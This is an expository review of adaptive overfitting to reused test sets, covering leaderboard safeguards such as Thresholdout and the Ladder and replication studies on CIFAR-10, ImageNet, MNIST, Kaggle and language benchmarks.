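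With 500 variables, the classifier's accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was more than 63%, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. The formula for the majority vote predicts this, because the filter keeps variables whose holdout correlations average about 1.5 standard deviations instead of 0.8, and Φ(1.5√(500/10,000)) is 63%. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the classifier no longer overfitted to the holdout set. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables were informative about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

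The experiment used a threshold of 0.04, so the reported accuracy could be off by up to four points whenever the two sets roughly agreed. It also used less noise than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. For 1,000 questions, an error of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, their theorem requires about 7 million holdout examples, while using a fresh test set for every question would take about 2.1 million in total. Thresholdout has a theoretical advantage only with far more than 1,000 questions.

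A neural network that gets every training picture right but errs on 5% of new ones would probably use up some of the budget with each submission, because its training and test accuracies differ by five points every time. Organisers could avoid this by replacing the training accuracy with another estimate, such as accuracy on a separate validation set, since the theorem allows any estimate.

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, object that an analyst who explores freely will propose many overfitted hypotheses, and about n² of these exhaust even the best budget. Their alternative reports only whether a hypothesis passed. The analyst can then test exponentially many false hypotheses, as long as the search stops after a few have passed. Because a pass doesn't show how accurate a hypothesis is, the analyst needs a second holdout set to measure that.

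### The Ladder

A leaderboard has a narrower purpose than a general holdout set, since it mainly has to show the best result so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder uses this to limit feedback. The organisers choose a step size η and keep a current best error, R, which is infinite at the start. For each submission:

1. Compute the model's test error.
2. If it is lower than R by more than η, set R to the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
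3. Otherwise, leave R unchanged.
4. Report R.

A contestant sees the same score whether their model is slightly better than the record, slightly worse or much worse. The majority vote therefore fails, because the contestant can't tell which classifiers to reverse. With a step of five points, the first random classifier scores 50%, and the next 999 almost certainly all receive that same score.

The proof counts the possible records of feedback. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so R can fall by η at most about 1/η times. To describe everything the contestant has seen after k submissions, it is enough to list when R changed and to what value. This takes about (1/η) log₂(k/η) bits, whereas exact scores would take a separate entry for every submission. A contestant's behaviour can then lead to only a limited number of models, and the union bound covers them all with a margin of about √(log(k/η) / (ηn)).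 Rounding and ignored improvements add an error of up to η. Making the two errors equal gives a total of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

This bound applies to leaderboard error, the largest difference at any time between R and the lowest population error among the models submitted so far. The bound grows only with the logarithm of k, so it remains meaningful for far more than n² submissions. The hardness results do not apply because the analyst in those proofs relies on accurate answers to most of a very long series of questions. The Ladder gives a new estimate only when a submission clearly beats the record, which can happen only about 1/η times.

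The Ladder's guarantee is loose, even though its margin grows slowly with the number of submissions. With the best choice of η for 10,000 test examples, Blum and Hardt's theorem gives a margin of about 16 percentage points for 1,000 submissions, 17 for 10,000 and 19 for a million. The majority vote gains only ten points from 1,000 exact scores, so for a contest of that size the proven margin is wider than the damage from this attack. But the Ladder stops the attack completely.

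Some of the slack may be unavoidable. Blum and Hardt showed that no method can get leaderboard error below order √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) randomized the algorithm and improved the error's dependence on n from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. Any further improvement would also improve the best known methods for general adaptive questions, where progress has stalled.

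A fixed step of several points would hide most real progress, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own step. It reports a new score if the improvement over the previous best model exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two. In Yadav and Bottou's example, two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors on 10,000 digits. On 50 of those digits, one classifier is right and the other is wrong, so the standard error is √50, or about seven errors, and an improvement of 30 is large enough for the Ladder to report the new score. The proof does not cover this version, and Blum and Hardt call its significance test primarily heuristic. In their simulation, it kept the majority vote's bias within the range expected from the best of k random classifiers.

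They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a 200-team Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. Kaggle's own leaderboard had shown little overfitting in that contest, so the replay could not show a benefit from the Ladder, but it is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable.

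If organisers run a separate Ladder for each team, contestants can get around the limit by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. By that bound, Baidu's 30 accounts on ImageNet would have required 30 times as many examples. Blum and Hardt suggest instead running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, a method that does not depend on who submitted a model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the protection also weakens when a leaderboard ranks models by several criteria.

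### Overfitting without intent

The worst-case results assume an analyst who ignores the task and extracts information from noise, for example by submitting 1,000 random classifiers. It is reasonable to doubt that these results apply to people who want their models to work. Feldman and colleagues remark that if the pessimistic bound described practice, holdout sets would probably be much less useful than they are. They also think a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to carry out the more sophisticated attacks by accident.

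The simpler attacks are closer to normal work. Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst follows the common strategy of finding variables that predict the label, checking them on held-out data and combining the ones that pass. Feldman and colleagues point out that a weighted version of the majority vote closely resembles boosting, a standard technique for combining weak models into a strong one. An analyst can apply these methods in good faith and still overfit by using the same holdout set both to choose the components and to judge the result.

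Even a researcher who isn't trying to exploit noise can inflate a test score by trying changes and keeping those that seem to work. Suppose again that the labels are coin flips and the test has 10,000 examples. The researcher starts with an arbitrary classifier, reverses its answers on a random 1% of all pictures and keeps the change if the test score rises. After 100 attempts, the classifier scores about 52.7% on the test, and after 1,000 about 58%. The majority vote reaches 53.2% and 60.0% with the same numbers of scores.

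The example depends on two conditions that real research meets only in part. First, none of the changes has any real value, so every gain is luck, whereas researchers mostly try changes they have some reason to expect will help. Second, each lucky answer stays in the classifier through all later steps, but a team that retrains a network after every change gets somewhat different errors each time and loses part of the earlier luck. A large adaptivity gap can therefore arise without intent, but only if many small gains from luck survive in the final model. Researchers may also respond only to clear improvements, and Blum and Hardt suggest that they then in effect follow the Ladder without knowing it.

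### Use in practice

These safeguards have barely changed how most people run tests. In 2019, Feldman and colleagues wrote that the standard holdout method was still widely used in benchmarks, data science competitions, scientific research and product testing. Blum and Hardt had said their self-adjusting Ladder was ready for a real competition, but they had tested it on simulations and old submissions.

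Kaggle used simpler measures. It limited how often contestants could submit and, to some extent, the precision of the scores they saw. It also kept a separate test set for the end of the contest, which Roelofs and colleagues note was used only once, to determine the final ranking. An inflated public score therefore could not win a prize, though it could still mislead contestants during the contest. A permanent benchmark such as CIFAR-10 has no end date at which to use a second test set, and its labels are already public, so no algorithm can control what researchers learn from them.

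Newer benchmarks often report more than a single accuracy score. Allouah and Duchi describe reporting separate results for each task as common in practice. This detail helps developers find where a model fails, but Thresholdout and the Ladder would withhold much of it.

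## What fresh test data have shown

Researchers measure the effect of repeated use in practice by collecting new examples and running published models on them. Nobody designed those models around the new examples, so if a model scores lower on them than on the old test set, adaptive reuse may have inflated its old score.

### Three parts of a drop in accuracy

A lower score can also mean that the new examples are harder, or that the model was unlucky. Recht and colleagues therefore split the increase in a model's error into three parts:

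new test error − old test error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the part of the change in the model's error that is due to adaptive reuse. The distribution gap is the part that arises because the new examples come from a slightly different distribution, and the sampling error is the part due to chance in which examples ended up in the new test set.

The sampling error is easy to limit because the new examples are independent of every model. With 10,000 new examples, a score lies within one percentage point of its long-run value with 95% confidence, and within two points with 99.99% confidence. A drop of ten points is therefore far too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

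Separating the other two parts is harder. If a model scores eight points lower on the new test set, it may have been tuned to the old pictures, or the new pictures may be harder, and its two scores aren't enough to tell which. The cleanest solution would be to collect one large set of examples, split it at random into two test sets and keep one hidden for years. The distribution gap would then be zero. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden half for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they repeated the original creators' steps for choosing pictures and compared many models of different ages.

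### New pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set from Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. Tiny Images holds 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords. Every CIFAR-10 picture has an exact duplicate there, so the researchers could look up its keyword. They took the 25 most common keywords for each class and matched their proportions in the new set. The proportions matter because the classes are odd mixtures. The most common keyword for "airplane", for example, is "stealth bomber".

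One author then did the job of the students whom CIFAR-10's creators had paid to label pictures, and selected about 9,000 candidates. A second author did the creators' job and threw out unclear pictures. They also removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures, and ran no model on the new pictures until the set of about 2,000 was final.

For the 2019 ImageNet replication, Recht and colleagues downloaded candidate pictures that had been uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in the old set and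 choose ten new pictures per class to match. The new test set, now known as ImageNet-v2, has 10,000 pictures.

Every model scored lower on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Collection | Model | Accuracy on old test set | Accuracy on new test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (a method older than deep networks) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
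| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best on old set) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (a method older than deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best on old set) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

On ImageNet, the drop in accuracy equals about five years of progress, but the order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet fell from first place to third and its close relative NASNet rose from fourth to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new pictures. Some small improvements were larger on the new test data. In the 2018 study, a training method called Cutout raised one network's accuracy by 0.1 points on the old CIFAR-10 test set and by about 1.5 points on the new one.

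A straight line fits the relation between accuracy on the old and new test sets well. Its slope is 1.69 for CIFAR-10 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 for ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19). A model that scored one percentage point higher than another on the old CIFAR-10 test set therefore scored about 1.7 points higher on the new one, on average.

### The argument from diminishing returns

Recht and colleagues conclude from these slopes that adaptive reuse is an unlikely cause of the drops. Their argument has three steps:

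1. Later models come after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so they had more chance to adapt to it.
2. If adaptation caused the drops, later models would lose more than earlier ones. A point gained on the old test set would bring less than a point on the new one, and the slope would be below 1.
3. Both slopes are above 1.

Step 1 is plausible for benchmarks on which each paper builds on the last. Step 2 is weaker because it assumes that the adaptivity gap keeps growing. Recht and colleagues concede that adaptation could instead make every model lose about the same number of points, and the slope would not show this.

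Simple selection produces almost exactly this pattern. In the earlier example of equally good models, the best of 1,000 gained about 0.7 points by luck, and the best of a million would gain about 1.1, so the last 999,000 models add only 0.4 points. The slope can therefore rule out adaptation that accumulates from model to model, but not a roughly constant gap of about a point.

However, a constant gap cannot explain most of the ImageNet drop. AlexNet won the 2012 competition, so its designers could not have learned from years of published scores on the competition's pictures. Its score still fell by 12.5 points, more than the scores of the two later networks in the table.

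### Why a harder test set steepens the line

The third step also raises the question of whether a harder test set could by itself produce a slope above 1. If so, some adaptation might go undetected when the line is steep. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that helps answer this, although they warn against treating it as the true explanation.

In their model, every picture has a difficulty τ and every classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

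Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Now take a second test set with the same spread of difficulties but a higher mean. For every classifier, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount, d. In other words,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − d,

where Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy back into a position on the normal curve. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same shift costs a classifier near 85% many more points than one near 98%. Better classifiers lose less, and the slope exceeds 1 without any change in how well anyone's model generalises.

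The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation closely. A shift of 0.45 turns accuracies of 85.6%, 93.0% and 98.4% into 73.0%, 84.8% and 95.5%. The measured values were 73.1%, 84.9% and 95.5%. A uniformly harder test set is therefore enough to explain the slope of 1.69. The ImageNet slope is closer to 1 because most ImageNet accuracies lie nearer the middle of the curve, where a shift lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

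If the new pictures are harder, we would expect a slope above 1 without adaptation. Some adaptation could lower the slope and still leave it above 1, so a slope above 1 doesn't rule out adaptation. The better check is whether the shift is larger for later models than for earlier ones. It isn't on CIFAR-10, where the shift is 0.45 for both random features and the best network.

That check could not have detected an adaptivity gap of a few tenths of a point. If half a point of the best network's 98.4% had come from adaptation, the same shift would have put it at about 94.4% on the new pictures, just outside the confidence interval of 94.5% to 96.4%. In the controlled experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, tuning on CIFAR-10 test data gained less than a few tenths of a point.

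On ImageNet, the shift is about 0.32 for Fisher vectors and AlexNet and about 0.35 for the modern networks in the table. Either an adaptivity gap of roughly one point in the modern networks or a slightly wider spread of difficulty among the new pictures would explain the difference. Sampling error alone makes AlexNet's new score uncertain by one point.

### How much depends on the choice of pictures

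Recht and colleagues showed directly that the choice of pictures matters. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, using different selection rules. One contained pictures that at least 70% of the workers had selected, and the other the ten most frequently selected pictures for each class.

| Rule for choosing new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
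|---|---|---|
| Match the old set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets were new to every model, so any advantage the models had gained from the old test set affected all three comparisons equally. The 14-point range in accuracy must therefore come from differences between the pictures. That range is about as wide as the range of accuracies among the convolutional networks after AlexNet. On the set with the easiest pictures, the models did better than on the original test set.

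Retuning the CIFAR-10 models recovered only about 0.6 points. On average, people labelled the new CIFAR-10 pictures about as accurately as the old ones, so the new pictures seem to be harder only for machines.

Models scored almost 12 points lower on the matched set than on the original ImageNet pictures, even though the matched set had a higher average selection frequency (0.73 versus 0.71) and should have been slightly easier.

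### A bias in the replication

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to noise in the selection frequencies. About ten workers judged each picture, so the measured frequency could differ considerably from the share of all workers who would have selected it.

Suppose eight of ten workers select a picture. If it comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool, which contains many poor matches, it probably had a lucky draw of workers, and its true selection frequency is somewhat lower than 0.8. If it comes from ImageNet, whose creators had already removed the poor matches, its true frequency is probably higher than 0.8. Matching pictures from the two sources on measured frequency therefore tends to pair a worse Flickr picture with a better ImageNet one. Luck inflates the score of the best of many models in the same way.

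In a simplified version of the process, Engstrom and colleagues calculated that a share

(α + β) / (n + α + β)

of the new test set has the quality of the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of workers per picture, and α and β describe how quality varies in the pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the share is 4/14, or 29%. More workers reduce it, but no finite number removes it.

To measure the bias, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture from ImageNet-v2 and from part of the old set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas before, the new pictures had the higher average. Both figures are higher than before, probably because they admitted only workers with good records. The bias also appeared in the original workers' answers. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of these workers per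 picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

They then estimated how the models would have scored on the new set if its true selection frequencies had matched those of the old one. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Measurements from forty workers still contain some noise, and a standard correction for it reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A third method, which fits curves to the unknown true frequencies, gave a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

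The remaining 3.6 points may come from adaptation, from other differences between the picture sets or from both. Engstrom and colleagues name two further biases that could explain some of the remainder. Some workers select more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, which adds noise that the correction does not account for. The old pictures also had to satisfy two groups of judges years apart, while the new ones had to satisfy only the second. The average adaptivity gap on ImageNet could be larger than 3.6 points only if the new pictures were easier than the old ones in some other way.

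The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, which fell from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09 on the same models. A slope near 1 still shows no diminishing returns, and 1 is now roughly the right value for comparison because the two sets are nearly equal in difficulty. But the interval extends down to 0.92, which would mean that models gained only 9.2 points on the new test set for every ten gained on the old one.

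### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST once had the kind of hidden test set that Recht and colleagues wanted, because its creators never released 50,000 of the test digits. Those digits were later lost, but the source material survived in a larger handwriting collection from NIST, the US standards agency, so Yadav and Bottou set out to process it again as MNIST's creators had.

The only description of the original processing was two paragraphs long and vague about how the creators had cropped, resized and centred the digits. Yadav and Bottou wrote a first version of the program, then looked for digits they could recognise in both collections, such as the lightest zero. They compared the grey pixels at the edges of these digits and corrected the program until an algorithm could match nearly all the reconstructed training digits to the originals. In the final version, 59,853 of the 60,000 training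 digits lined up with their originals, and the other 147 were off by one pixel.

They adjusted the program using only training digits, which left the test digits as an independent check. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, misclassified 0.82% of the original test digits and 0.81% of their reconstructions, so the reconstruction made practically no difference. The same network misclassified 1.08% of the 50,000 recovered digits.

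| Model | Error on the 10,000 public digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 |
| Combination of three modern networks | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 |

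Every model did worse on the recovered digits. Adaptation could explain this, but so could the public digits being slightly easy by chance, which would have improved every model's score. The result for k-nearest neighbours suggests the second explanation. This method gives a digit the most common label among the k most similar training digits, so it has little to adapt apart from k. Its error still rose by 0.24 points, although that increase is within its sampling error.

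The public digits were also not drawn fully at random. High-school students wrote about half of them and Census Bureau employees wrote the rest, but the employees' half is a consecutive block from only 48 writers. Yadav and Bottou note that the employees' digits are very clean and contribute little to the total error, which limits how much the choice of writers can matter.

Even if adaptation caused the whole increase, the largest adaptivity gap in the table would be 0.41 points after 25 years of use. The relative change is less trivial, since VGG-11's error rate is 43% higher on the recovered digits than on the public ones. The ranking was more stable. Only two neighbouring pairs changed places among the ten models whose error rates Yadav and Bottou list. One was VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which differ by four errors in 10,000 on the public digits.

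### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions come closer still to the ideal experiment, because each has a private test set for the final ranking as well as a public one. The organisers mix the two and release all the examples without labels or any sign of which set each belongs to. If the split is random, the distribution gap is zero, and the difference between a model's public and private scores is its adaptivity gap plus random variation.

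Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In all but one of these, the submissions' public and private scores were close to equal.

The busiest competition received 35,247 submissions on a public test set of 249,344 examples. With that many exact scores on a two-class test of the same size, one contestant could have used the majority vote to gain about 12 points without learning anything. The actual submissions showed little sign of overfitting, even among the top 10%.

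An average over all submissions might hide overfitting among the leaders, who have the most reason to tune to the public score. In two of the four largest accuracy competitions, the top 10% of submissions showed a visible difference of about one point. The public scores were too high in a contest to predict insurance purchases, as adaptation would make them, but too low in a speech recognition contest.

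Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split would produce differences as large as the observed ones. Large differences were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, made before any feedback. Mild adaptation would produce this pattern. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, even though many contestants use the same software and make similar errors. Also, with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

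In most competitions, the average difference between public and private accuracy lay between −2 and +2 points, with about as many negative values as positive ones. Adaptation can only push it upwards, so this symmetry suggests chance. Five competitions had larger differences, and each had an unusual test set:

- In a contest on robots that detect what surface they are on, the organisers had not split the examples at random.
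- One competition had about 4,000 examples of brain recordings, but they came from only seven people.
- One had a public test set of 90 examples.
- Two had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, based on the competitions scored by accuracy, though they say a firm recommendation needs broader study. Results looked similar in the other 86 competitions, which used different scoring rules, but the researchers could not run the same statistical checks with Kaggle's records.

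Kaggle competitions avoid the main weakness of the ImageNet replication because they need no new pictures. They also cover many more kinds of data and model. But each competition ends after a fixed period, so they cannot show what happens when a field spends decades reusing designs that did well on one test set.

### A test that needs no new data

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári tried to detect adaptation from the old test set alone. For each correctly classified picture, their method searches for a shift of a few pixels that makes the model err, though people would still give the picture the same label. The method then computes a second estimate of the model's error, which includes the new mistakes but gives each misclassified picture a lower weight. The weight is 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of neighbouring pictures that the shifts turn into that misclassified picture.

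If a model is independent of the test set, the extra mistakes and the lower weights cancel on average, so the two estimates of its error agree. A model adapted to the test pictures makes unusually few errors on them, but the shifted versions are partly new to it, so the estimates should differ. The cancellation requires a shifted picture to be as likely to occur in the data as the original.

The first version of *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) reported strong evidence of adaptation on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a network similar to VGG 1,250 times with different random seeds. Their statistical test was inconclusive for single runs, but when averaged over all runs, it rejected independence between the network and the test set with 97% confidence. Several versions of another design, Wide ResNet, gave similar results.

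The published version, *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári), covers only ImageNet and no longer contains the CIFAR-10 result. According to a footnote, the method does not apply to MNIST or CIFAR-10 because their pictures are centred or nearly so. A shifted picture is therefore less typical than the original, and the two error estimates can differ even without any adaptation to the test set.

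The first version had tried to avoid this problem by enlarging the pictures and training on random crops, but it tested the models on central crops, so the test pictures were still centred. A control on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures from Recht and colleagues was too small to distinguish them from the old test set. It showed no sign of dependence, which seemed to support the finding, but random subsets of the old test set of the same size gave similar results.

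On ImageNet, the method detected no adaptation to the 50,000 evaluation pictures, either for VGG-16 or for ResNet-50 trained 120 times. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method also has trouble detecting overfitting that certainly exists. When Werpachowski and colleagues applied it to VGG-16's own training pictures, it detected the model's dependence on them using all 1.27 million pictures, but not using a sample about as large as the evaluation set.

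### Replications in language tasks

Most of this evidence comes from image tests. For current language models, a difference in scores between the old and new versions of a test can also reflect earlier exposure to the questions, but two older language benchmarks allow a more direct comparison.

SQuAD, released in 2016, asks a model to answer questions by marking a span of words in a Wikipedia passage. The main score, F1, measures how much the marked words overlap with a correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built a new test set of 7,938 questions. They drew articles from the same list the original creators had used, took the text as it stood in mid-2016 and gave paid workers almost the same instructions. Contestants had uploaded their programs to a shared platform, so the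 researchers could run more than 100 models exactly as submitted.

The old and new scores differed by 1.5 points on average. The slope of new scores against old ones was 0.92, and a slope below 1 would count as diminishing returns by the standard that Recht and colleagues applied to images. The best models score more than 40 points above the first baseline on the old test, so the slope implies that about three points of that gain do not carry over to the new one.

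Miller and colleagues nevertheless see no evidence of adaptive overfitting. They argue that if later models had improved only on the old questions, their scores on new questions would level off, but the line relating old scores to new ones stays almost perfectly straight. This rules out a plateau, though not a small, steady loss. Faulty questions in the new set could also cause such a loss, since they lower strong models' scores more than weak models', but removing them by hand made almost no difference.

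A second comparison was between SQuAD's development set, which has public answers, and its test set, whose answers are secret. Researchers tune heavily on the development set, so adaptation should raise scores there first. All but three of the models scored about the same on both sets.

Changing the source of the text had a much larger effect. Average scores fell by 3.8 points on questions about *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers answered some of the questions themselves, and their scores fell by at most 3.0 points.

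The second benchmark, CoNLL-2003, tests how well models find the names of people, places and organisations in Reuters news stories. Nearly all its test stories date from three days in December 1996. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, labelled stories from the same three days in 2020 and tested more than 20 models trained on the original data. Changes in score ranged from a 20% loss for an older network to a 1% gain for one of the newest, and the slope was 2.73.

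Liu and Ritter take this slope as evidence against adaptation, but it is hard to interpret. Many of the newer models had first learned from large collections of recent text, which gave them an advantage on news from 2020 unrelated to the old test set. That advantage would steepen the line and could hide diminishing returns.

Their other check avoids the change in dates. They pooled the original stories, split them at random into new training, development and test sets of the same sizes, and retrained the models. If years of work had adapted the designs to the old test stories, scores should have fallen on the new split. Most scores rose slightly, and the largest loss they report among the main models was 1.5%. However, the random split spreads the December stories across all three sets, so the same names may appear in training and testing. That would make the new test easier and could offset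 a small adaptivity gap.

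## Why the damage has been smaller than the theory allows

In theory, 1,000 exact scores are enough to inflate the result on a two-class test of 10,000 examples by ten percentage points. Tests on fresh data limit the adaptivity gap to much less, at most 0.4 points on MNIST and probably no more than a few points on ImageNet, although researchers have evaluated far more than 1,000 models on each. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some about the models and the tests and others about how people use scores.

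### Models that make the same mistakes

The standard margin for k models comes from adding up each model's chance of getting a misleading score. The sum is roughly accurate only if different test sets give misleading scores to different models. If two models make nearly the same mistakes, a test set that happens to be easy for one is also easy for the other, so the sum counts the same chance of a misleading score twice.

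*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the similarity of two models as the probability that both are right or both are wrong on a random example. Across the 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to much more accurate successors, the average similarity was 0.85. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have averaged 0.62. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on another 4.7%.

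To see what this does to luck, take 1,000 models that all have a population accuracy of 75.6%, the average of the 66, and test them on 50,000 pictures. Each score has a standard error of 0.19 points. With independent mistakes, the best model gains 3.24 standard errors by luck, or about 0.62 points. If every pair has a similarity of 0.85, the models share part of their luck, and the share that is not common to all of them is

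(1 − 0.85) / (2 × 0.756 × 0.244) ≈ 0.41

of the variance. Only this part can lift one model above the others. Its standard deviation is √0.41, or 0.64, times the full standard error, so the best model gains only about 0.40 points. The best of about 30 independent models would gain the same amount, so in this respect 1,000 similar models count as about 30.

Mania and colleagues' formal result replaces the k models with a smaller number, N, of reference models. Each of the k models must have a similarity of at least η to one reference model that is no less accurate and to one that is no more accurate. If the k models were fixed in advance, then

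P(some score is off by ε or more) ≤ 2N exp(−nε²/2) + 2k exp(−(nε/4) ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − η)))).

The first term covers the reference models, and the second covers the differences between them and the k models. As η approaches 1, the second term vanishes and only N matters.

The constants in this formula are too loose for tests of practical size, so Mania and colleagues calculated the probabilities numerically for ImageNet. They required a 95% probability that every score on the 50,000 pictures would be within one point of the truth. The ordinary union bound allows 257,397 models of average accuracy, and accounting for the measured similarity between models allows about four times as many.

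The number rises to about 100 million under a further assumption, that every picture is either easy, so every model gets it right, or hard, so the models make mistakes on it independently. Arora and Zhang object that this independence is difficult to verify. Mania and colleagues say that the mistakes of ImageNet models are not exactly independent, but they expect the dependence to make overfitting even harder. The fourfold improvement does not need this assumption.

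Similarity is also high among the models that researchers try but never publish. Mania and colleagues ran DARTS, which automatically searches for network designs using earlier results, on CIFAR-10. Twenty random designs from the search averaged 96.8% accuracy and 97.5% similarity, compared with the roughly 93.8% similarity expected if their mistakes were independent. A bound that accounts for this similarity allowed 9.9 times as many models as the ordinary bound.

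These calculations treat the models as fixed in advance. For adaptive reuse, the reference models have to cover every model the researcher might have built in response to any possible scores. If a small enough set of reference models exists, the worst-case error falls from order √(k/n) to order k^(1/4)/√n, as it does when organisers add noise. But for 1,000 models on 50,000 pictures, the theorem requires a similarity η of about 0.9998, far above the measured 0.85.

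Similarity between successive models is not enough either. In the earlier example, a researcher reverses 1% of a classifier's answers and keeps the change if the score rises, so each candidate agrees with the current classifier on 99% of examples. The score still climbs by eight points in 1,000 attempts because the small changes add up, and the last classifier agrees with the first on only about half of the examples. ImageNet models have not drifted apart in this way, but Mania and colleagues leave open why they are so similar and whether the same holds outside image classification.

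One likely reason is that researchers copy designs and code from one another. Copying makes new models resemble old ones, which limits how much luck a new comparison can add, but it also preserves any luck in the old models' scores.

### Comparing two models on the same examples

Similarity also makes comparisons more precise, because the luck that two models share cancels out. Suppose the first of two models is wrong on a examples that the second gets right, and the second is wrong on b examples that the first gets right. Yadav and Bottou conclude with 95% confidence that the first model is worse if

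a − b ≥ 1.7 √(a + b).

In the most favourable case, where the worse model also misses every example the better one misses, four additional errors in 10,000 are enough to show that it is worse. That is a difference of 0.04 percentage points, about a tenth of the difference needed to separate the two models' confidence intervals.

Yadav and Bottou checked whether choices made on the public MNIST digits were still good on the 50,000 recovered digits. For k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines, the best settings were the same on both sets. For a network with one hidden layer, 700 units did best on the public digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but networks with 300 to 1,100 units all performed about equally well.

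This helps keep rankings reliable, but it doesn't explain why the bias in absolute scores has been small. It also doesn't remove the unfair advantage of a model tuned more heavily to the test set than its rival.

### Many possible labels

On a two-class test, anyone who learns that an answer is wrong also knows the right one. With 1,000 classes, 999 possibilities remain. Feldman and colleagues studied how much this slows down an attacker who initially knows nothing about the labels, so that all m classes are equally likely for every example. They proved that k exact scores on n examples can raise test accuracy above the chance level of 1/m by at most the order of

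max( √(k log n / (nm)), k log n / n ).

When k is below about n/m, ignoring logarithms, the first term is larger, and the number of scores needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to m.

The proof starts by fixing one possible list of k scores. An attacker who receives that list will submit a particular set of answers, each of which matches a random label with probability 1/m. With many classes, the number of matches is rarely far above its average of n/m. The proof then applies the union bound to all (n + 1)^k possible lists. The protection grows faster with the number of classes than the information in each label does. Going from two classes to 1,000 multiplies the bits needed to specify a label by ten, but for small k it multiplies the lower bound on the number of scores needed for a given amount of overfitting by 500.

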